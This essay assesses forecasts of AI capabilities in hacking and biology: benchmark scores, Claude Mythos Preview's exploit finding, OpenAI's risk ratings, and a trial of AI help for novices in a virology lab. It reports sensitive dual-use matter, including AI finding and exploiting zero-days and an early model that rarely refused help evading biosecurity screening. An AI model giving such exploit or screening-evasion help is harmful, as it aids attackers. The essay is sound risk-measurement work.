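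Researchers have since measured how long a hacking task AI can complete, but with different definitions. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, whereas Dean used a 50% success rate and a team of five. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also uses 50%, and estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reach that rate on tasks that take experts a little over three hours. When the testers let GPT-5.3 Codex work longer on the tasks it had failed, the estimate for that model rose to 10.5 hours.

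Dean's 50 minutes for five people is about 4.2 person-hours, which is between those two results, so the forecast looks accurate if the measured times are taken as they are. If the test tasks were as unusually solvable as Dean believed competition tasks to be, the measured times should also be divided by five. That gives 0.6 to 2.1 hours, which would make the forecast two to seven times too high. Unlike the Cybench forecast, the horizon forecast can't be scored, at least until someone measures the horizon as defined in the forecast.

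### Forecasts about unknown flaws in real software

In a competition, the organisers know each task has a solution, but someone who attacks real software may have to find a flaw that its makers don't know about. Such a flaw is often called a zero-day because the makers have had zero days to fix it. The attacker must then write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and AI might be much better at one than the other.

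Expert forecasts of when AI would reach particular hacking abilities seem to be scarcer than similar forecasts in biology. One likely reason is that milestones are hard to choose. "AI finds an unknown flaw" was already out of date by January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, described an exploitable one that Google's Big Sleep system had found. The report also judged that AI still could not beat human experts. Without guidance, models could not solve competition tasks that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

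A harder milestone, such as finding serious flaws as well as a good human researcher does, had no agreed test. Progress towards it was gradual:

- In summer 2024, an AI system found and fixed a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a US military research agency's challenge, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.
- In spring 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used the best models of the time to find 15 unknown flaws in publicly available software.
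- In the final of the military agency's competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it also found some that nobody had planted.

Someone forecasting in early 2025 could reasonably have treated any of these as the moment when AI "could find unknown flaws".

For *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in AI and security when AI would be able to carry out eight kinds of attack activity on its own. One was finding both known and unknown flaws in a system such as a web server. On average, respondents expected AI to be capable of the eight activities in a little over two years. The forecast for finding flaws can't be scored as the virology forecast can, because the paper gives no separate average for it and no date for the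 survey, and the question combined known flaws with unknown ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It also combined several flaws into longer attacks. One flaw it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic limited access to around 40 organisations, which used the model to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing.

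AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level competition tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

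The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but leaves open whether it could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial system, after getting stuck in the system's ordinary computer network.

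Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than even an accurate projection of the earlier trend would have predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, at a level the line would have reached around November 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to 13 months, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the model was almost certainly ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

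The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. It points to a test on which the best models of early 2026 scored around 80% and Mythos Preview scored 93%, only slightly above the projected level. But 13 points is a larger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle, and here it equals 1.20 in log-odds. Epoch AI also notes that several of the tests first used to judge the model were nearly solved, which hid differences between the strongest models. Most of the improvement in Epoch's index came from newer and harder tests, which are better evidence of whether the model was on trend.

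It's much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 monthly average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations were searching much harder. If a hypothetical team finds ten flaws for every $1 million it spends, raising its budget from $1 million to $3 million would let it find 30 flaws with no improvement in the AI.

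Individual projects had mixed results with the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite security researchers. In curl, a very heavily checked data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantage in this kind of work is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws matter. That saves human time, which was still a constraint. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users needed people to direct the models and check their results.

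So the outcome depends on the wording of the forecast. If the question had been when AI would regularly write working exploits for real software, April 2026 would be a reasonable answer. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do. If the question had been when AI would find unknown flaws, the answer would be 2024. A question about when AI would find them better than experts might still be unresolved.

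*AI 2027* contained something like a forecast of this. In its story, a leading company's model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to program. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* points out that Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview's abilities, a few months after the date in the story. FutureSearch is not a neutral judge, because it helped forecast the scenario's timeline, and it admits that a story is hard to score for accuracy. Readers also tend to remember the claims that came true out of the many in a long scenario.

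The release of Mythos Preview also prompted new forecasts. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that competitors could build something similar in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Five weeks later, in mid-May, Axios reported that outside tests suggested a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. By that account, a competitor caught up about five months before the earliest date in Graham's estimate. However, Epoch AI found that the standard GPT-5.5 was close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview but well behind the April version at writing exploits. Graham's forecast is hard to resolve without a definition of "similar".

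Security leaders made a more worrying prediction the same month. CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* describes a joint report by three security organisations, with contributions from several former senior US officials. The report warned, without giving a date or a number, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

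The evidence so far is inconclusive. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the firms in Project Glasswing, found in November that access to AI had led the firms to disclose many more flaws, but that attackers had not been using these extra flaws. The number of zero-days in the firms' products did not change, so there was no sign that the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them. Zero-day attacks did not surge either. But these firms had early access to the model and large security teams, and the warning was mostly about organisations that have neither.

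## Forecasts of when developers would declare a model high-risk

In the AI Digest survey that covered Cybench, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its own models "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks by the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a model as High for biology and chemistry, and the survey question eventually resolved as yes. But OpenAI had no firm proof that the model met its definition of High, and it had rewritten that definition in April.

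OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's rules, describes who is involved in rating a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Anyone forecasting a rating has to predict what AI will be able to do, how cautious these people will be when the evidence is unclear, and whether they will change the rules before rating the model.

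Two people can therefore give the same forecast for very different reasons. In a hypothetical example, one forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will become dangerous enough for the high-risk rating. This forecaster thinks the company is 80% likely to give the rating if that happens, and 20% likely to give it as a precaution if it doesn't. A second forecaster sees only a 20% chance of such dangerous AI but expects a more cautious company, which is 90% likely to give the rating if AI becomes that dangerous and 40% likely if it doesn't. Both should forecast a 50% chance of the rating, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 both equal 0.5.

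### The four questions and their scores

The survey used the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which had four areas of risk and four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The questions concerned "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. Epoch AI gives these medians and outcomes:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
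|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

Model autonomy includes a model's ability to resist shutdown or improve itself. Persuasion is its ability to change people's beliefs.

In a May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues instead gave the starting levels as low for CBRN and medium for cybersecurity. They probably mixed up the two, because a starting level of medium would have settled the cybersecurity question before it opened.

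The cybersecurity question resolved as yes when OpenAI gave a medium rating to Deep Research, its tool for long online research tasks. The autonomy question resolved as yes when OpenAI gave its o3-mini model a medium rating. Both ratings came before OpenAI changed its framework on 15 April 2025, less than three months after the survey closed.

The median forecasts' three squared errors average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

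This is almost no evidence about the respondents' skill. If the outcomes were independent and their true probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, a forecaster who gave those probabilities would still score worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time. The median forecasts imply a probability of about 12% (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65) that all three changes would happen, as they did, compared with 12.5% for a forecaster who answered 50% each time.

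The outcomes weren't independent either, since one company made all three decisions under one set of rules.

A few other forecasters gave similar answers. At one point, eight people on Metaculus gave the CBRN question a 25% probability, and 11 gave the persuasion question 52%.

### How the new framework affected the questions

Under the 2023 rules, a model was High for CBRN risks if it enabled an expert to develop a "novel threat vector" (a new means of attack) or gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. An introductory university biology course counted as basic training. A model could therefore be High for helping a student reproduce a known pathogen, or for helping a professional invent a weapon even if it was useless to students.

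In April 2025, OpenAI kept helping beginners as a criterion for its High rating but moved helping experts develop dangerous new weapons up to Critical. It also specified that, to be rated High, a model must help beginners meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. This may make the High rating easier to reach, because help that people could already get from earlier AI models counts toward it.

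OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a separate research category, dropped persuasion, and split model autonomy into three parts. The new version sets thresholds only for High and Critical, so OpenAI could no longer give medium ratings. The questions about medium ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy could still be resolved because OpenAI had already given those ratings.

The CBRN question was still open in May 2025, when Binksmith and colleagues announced that it would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. It resolved as yes instead. AI Futures Project notes that Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, was in charge of resolving the questions.

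Both decisions are defensible. A model that helps beginners create a known biological weapon would probably have been High under either version, which supports a yes. But the comparison with 2021 may have made High easier to reach, and OpenAI stopped giving a CBRN rating after April. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, which included the same question, still showed a 10% chance in July 2026 and had not been resolved, although Metaculus had resolved the cybersecurity question as yes.

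The average squared error depends heavily on how the CBRN question is resolved. If the question is void, the average falls from 0.26 to 0.14, much better than answering 50% each time. If it resolves as no, on the grounds that OpenAI never reported a High CBRN rating, the average is 0.12.

The organisers couldn't tie the question to a fixed version, as they had with Cybench, because OpenAI stopped using the old definitions. They could have said in advance that the closest new category would count, or named a panel to apply the 2023 definition to the evidence OpenAI published. With a panel, the answer would not have depended on how cautious OpenAI was, but the panel would have had to judge the model's abilities from test results that OpenAI found inconclusive.

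### Why OpenAI gave the High rating

Many respondents doubted that AI could come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also didn't expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help in creating CBRN threats, but Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong and writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

Another possible explanation is that respondents expected OpenAI to under-report risks. Epoch AI thinks this can explain only a small part of the error, because the same argument applies to the other risk areas. But the incentives differed between areas. Under the 2023 rules, a High rating meant that OpenAI should add safeguards to a model it released, while a Medium rating did not.

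Respondents gave probabilities of 30% and 40% to the changes from Medium to High, and 60% and 65% to the changes from Low to Medium. They may have believed that OpenAI would avoid burdensome ratings, or that High was much harder to reach. The forecasts fit both explanations equally well.

OpenAI's explanation gives only weak support to Epoch AI's conclusion. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, was the first model the company treated as High. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was taking a "precautionary approach". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the same. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not clearly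 rule out a comparable risk.

OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. Earlier in 2025, it had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If each model is only slightly better than the last, no single release will clearly cross the threshold, and a company that waits for an obvious jump may act too late.

The test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed:

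- On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median expert's 42%.
- On ten very hard biology questions that relied on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

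Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity also each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse harmful requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Beginners would still need practical skills and good judgement, and the model gave some wrong details that could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

The contrast with o3 shows that the rating depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025, despite its VCT result. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although SecureBio found that it performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that did not benefit much from searching several sources. ChatGPT agent's better searching may well justify the different rating. But a forecaster who knew every VCT score in advance couldn't have worked out which model OpenAI would first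 treat as High.

The respondents' 30% forecast was probably too low, since OpenAI was willing to give the high-risk rating without proof. They may still have been right that 2025 models would not help beginners much, especially since a later laboratory trial measured less help than forecasters expected. Epoch AI points to a study, apparently the Forecasting Research Institute's, in which biologists and superforecasters similarly underestimated AI, but the forecast they got wrong was of a score on a written test.

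OpenAI reduced GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The survey asked what OpenAI would have reported "as of December 31st 2025", and it is unclear whether the model's earlier, higher rating would count.

### OpenAI's ratings in late 2026

OpenAI now gives its newest models a higher risk rating for cybersecurity than for biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra is rated High for self-improvement, a level OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

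OpenAI's hacking ratings rose quickly. ChatGPT agent was below High in July 2025. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both hacking and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

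On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its then-unreleased model Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

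The August announcement was precautionary, like the biology rating a year earlier. Within four weeks, OpenAI had become more certain, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold". This rating is better evidence of what a model can do than the first High rating for biology, because OpenAI concluded that the model had the ability, not just that it might.

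OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, with stronger protections against misuse. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it released the model less than a month later. If survey respondents expected OpenAI to avoid high ratings because such ratings would delay its products, they probably overestimated the delay. They could hardly have known this in 2024, because OpenAI had not yet released a model with such a rating.

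Like VCT scores, the ratings don't measure how much help the public can get from a model. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's separate biological filters and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them from the start.

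The ratings are also too coarse to track gradual progress. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent did in July 2025, even though VCT scores rose considerably in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for High and Critical biological ability, so forecasters can still ask when a model will reach Critical. For hacking, Critical is already the top level, so models' ratings can't rise however much they improve, unless OpenAI changes its framework again.

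## Forecasts of how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory

When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High for biology in July 2025, it lacked firm proof that the model could help a beginner cause serious harm. The research nonprofit Active Site was already running a trial to measure part of this, how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it.

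This is the main case in which forecasters expected too much of AI. But because so few people succeeded, the trial is better evidence that the forecasts were too high than of how much AI helped.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

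Between late June and late August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but not the method, and nobody could advise them. They could repeat tasks as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

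The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results for single tasks look better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
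|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within each task come in sequence. Anyone who completes the fifth step has also completed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step.

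The strongest result was for growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test was one-sided, meaning that it could detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give a p-value about twice as large. The researchers also made several comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. AI probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

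### What the trial could detect

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% succeeding with AI. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant about 17%. Even if AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the most likely result would still have been no significant difference.

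The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a measure fixed in advance. A modest benefit still seems the best guess, and a very large one is unlikely.

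It is unclear whether AI would help beginners more or less outside the trial, and METR (2026), a research group, considers both possible. Luca Righetti of METR was a senior author of the trial. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI would help with either. They also had only 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas someone determined to succeed might keep going for a year.

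### What forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main result before they learned the outcome. The biosecurity experts' median answers fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
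| Assumption in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If the true success rate were 12%, about nine of 76 people would be expected to succeed, but five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time by chance.

The forecast for the AI group is much harder to defend. It implied about 21 successes, but there were four. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, the chance would have been only about 0.4%.

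Whether forecasters were wrong about uplift depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval for the ratio. They also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is above the 95% interval for the difference. By a rough calculation, that interval runs from nine points in favour of the internet alone to six points in favour of AI.

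Forecasters may also have given too little thought to the hardest task. A forecast that 27% would complete all three tasks implies that at least 27% would complete each one, but only 18% of the AI group produced the virus and only 16% assembled the DNA. Asking forecasters to predict the success rate for each task first might have helped.

### Did virologists do worse?

The virologists' medians were the furthest from the result, but the evidence that virologists in general would do worse is weak. Parry and colleagues compared them with the rest of the sample. For the AI group, the virologists' median was 40% and the others' was 20% (p = 0.065). For the internet group, the medians were 30% and 10% (p = 0.179), so a difference at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time if the two sets of people were alike.

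The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was even weaker, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can shift, so they are not ideal for judging whether medians differ.

Parry and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the answers at random. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This order is more likely than not to be real, but there were only 17 virologists, so recruiting a few different ones could have changed it.

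A stronger hint that accuracy differed between groups comes from the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately across 12 questions. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But all the questions concerned the same trial, and anyone pessimistic about beginners would have done well on most of them. A second trial with easier tasks might have favoured the virologists.

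### Why virologists may have been furthest off

The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners' abilities more than the effect of AI. Their median forecasts for beginners with and without AI were ten percentage points apart, close to the superforecasters' eight. The forecasters disagreed much more about how many beginners would succeed with only the internet, which virologists put at 30% and superforecasters at 8%.

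No one has tested why, so the explanations are conjecture. The most obvious is that specialists find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Someone who has grown cells every week for 15 years makes dozens of small decisions without noticing, and may leave them out when estimating how hard the work is for a beginner.

The beginners whom virologists know are also unusual. New students in a virology laboratory have chosen the subject and probably competed for their places, and a colleague will often spot their mistakes within minutes. The trial's participants had nobody to ask. A virologist who pictured a typical new student would therefore have overestimated how well the participants would do, even if the virologist remembered perfectly what it is like to be a new student.

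Superforecasters may have started from how experiments usually turn out. Hong and colleagues cite other research in which forecasters overestimated, on average, the effects of treatments in social science studies. A forecaster who knew this would have expected a smaller benefit from AI, even without knowing anything about viruses.

The virologists' profession can't fully explain their error, because the trial's planners made a similar one after consulting experts and running pilot tests. The planners' assumption for the AI group was almost exactly the virologists' median.

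The planners also overestimated the difficulty of some work. They expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak), SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on beginners' lack of hands-on skill. The result for growing cells supports their argument. The results for the other two core tasks are harder to interpret, since people can fail because they lack skill or because they followed a bad plan.

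### Beginners on computer-based tasks

AI helped beginners much more when they didn't have to do laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Participants were right about 5% of the time with only the internet and more than 17% of the time with AI.

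Accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The odds ratio is still useful for comparing the two studies. In the Active Site trial, it was about 1.8 for growing cells, the core task on which AI seemed to help most.

On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores, but did worse on the third, a test of molecular biology, scoring 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%.

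The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, typically one each. Participants did no better with AI on a long virology task, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the most important scientific paper, which left less for AI to find.

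Participants in both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why the gains were larger than in the trial. Safety filters can't explain it either, because the trial's models had none.

A more likely explanation is that beginners can pass a written test by copying a model's answers, even if they don't understand the questions. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of beginners with AI. Zhang and colleagues also found that people did better when they deferred more to the models.

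In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise bad advice and then carry out the good advice by hand. In the trial, two-fifths of the AI group never sent a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The people who used AI more weren't noticeably better at growing cells, so using the models more might not have been enough.

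Improvements at individual steps are also harder to see in the results of a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right, with no second attempts. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI makes two of the steps certain, the beginner would get a perfect score on a written test of those two steps, but the chance of finishing the job would rise only to 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

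A test score is therefore a poor predictor of how many beginners will succeed with a model's help, though it indicates reasonably well what advice the model can give. A forecaster who knew only that o3 had matched the top team on the VCT might well have guessed 27%.

### Bad advice from the models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis of the trial that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, found that the AI models were often wrong. The beginners' lack of practical skill may therefore not have been the only obstacle.

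The reanalysis looked at a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. But many of them had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task.

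The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, compared with 16% for the whole AI group. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group, or 32%, would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better at the rest of the task. It still suggests that bad planning, some of it due to bad advice, accounted for a large share of the failures.

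This makes the original forecasts look a little more reasonable. Some forecasters may have been right that beginners could follow good advice, but wrong to assume that the models already available in mid-2025 would give it.

The trial is a poor guide to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers think future trials could find more uplift.

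### Evidence since the trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The other evidence is more favourable to AI but less informative about how much AI helps beginners.

Britain's AI Security Institute describes its own studies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. The institute also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model.

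These findings may be consistent with the Active Site trial. Writing a plan is closer to the computer-based tasks, where AI helps a great deal. Beginners also succeeded with AI in the Active Site trial, where four of them completed all three core tasks, but five did so without AI. To show uplift in the laboratory, the institute would need to report how many beginners succeeded at the same work without a model.

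Developers are also testing models on material closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark should be a better guide than textbook questions to how well AI can give practical advice, but it tests AI working alone, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps a beginner.

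Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in early 2026 that leading AI companies were investing in more trials, and Active Site has committed to repeating its own. METR's Righetti proposes a trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

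### Forecasts of a repeat

Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again three months later, and 65 of the 77 responded. Learning the result slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, and most of them also lowered their forecasts for future trials. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with updated models, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

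The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of their answers running from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of five successes falls in that range. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance would produce exactly five less than a fifth of the time. The range shows how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, not how sure each person was, but their close agreement could give a reader too much confidence in the number.

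The forecasters may have overreacted to the first result. With four successes out of 77, the true rate for the models of 2025 could plausibly have been from about 1% to 13%. Lowering their forecast from 27% to 7% makes sense only if the trial is a good guide to newer models. They also answered long before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had mattered. If better advice doubled the success rate for assembling DNA and also helped people produce the virus, the share completing all three tasks could easily pass 11% well before 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the results will outpace these forecasts, as test scores have.

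For 2030, the middle half of the answers ran from 8% to 15%, which allows for more progress. A trial of the original size would probably detect a jump to 30%, but it would be too small to show whether 7% or 11% was the better forecast. Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart.

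## Why test scores rose sooner than forecast

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, but they mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. There are too few forecasting errors on the VCT and Cybench to show why, so forecasts about mathematics, programming and other subjects are also useful.

Forecasters may not have known how good existing models were, or may have measured progress on the wrong scale. They may have expected a recent burst of progress to fade, or assumed that technology usually changes slowly. It's also possible that most forecasts were reasonable and that the worst ones got the attention.

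### Forecasts outside biology and hacking

The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022.

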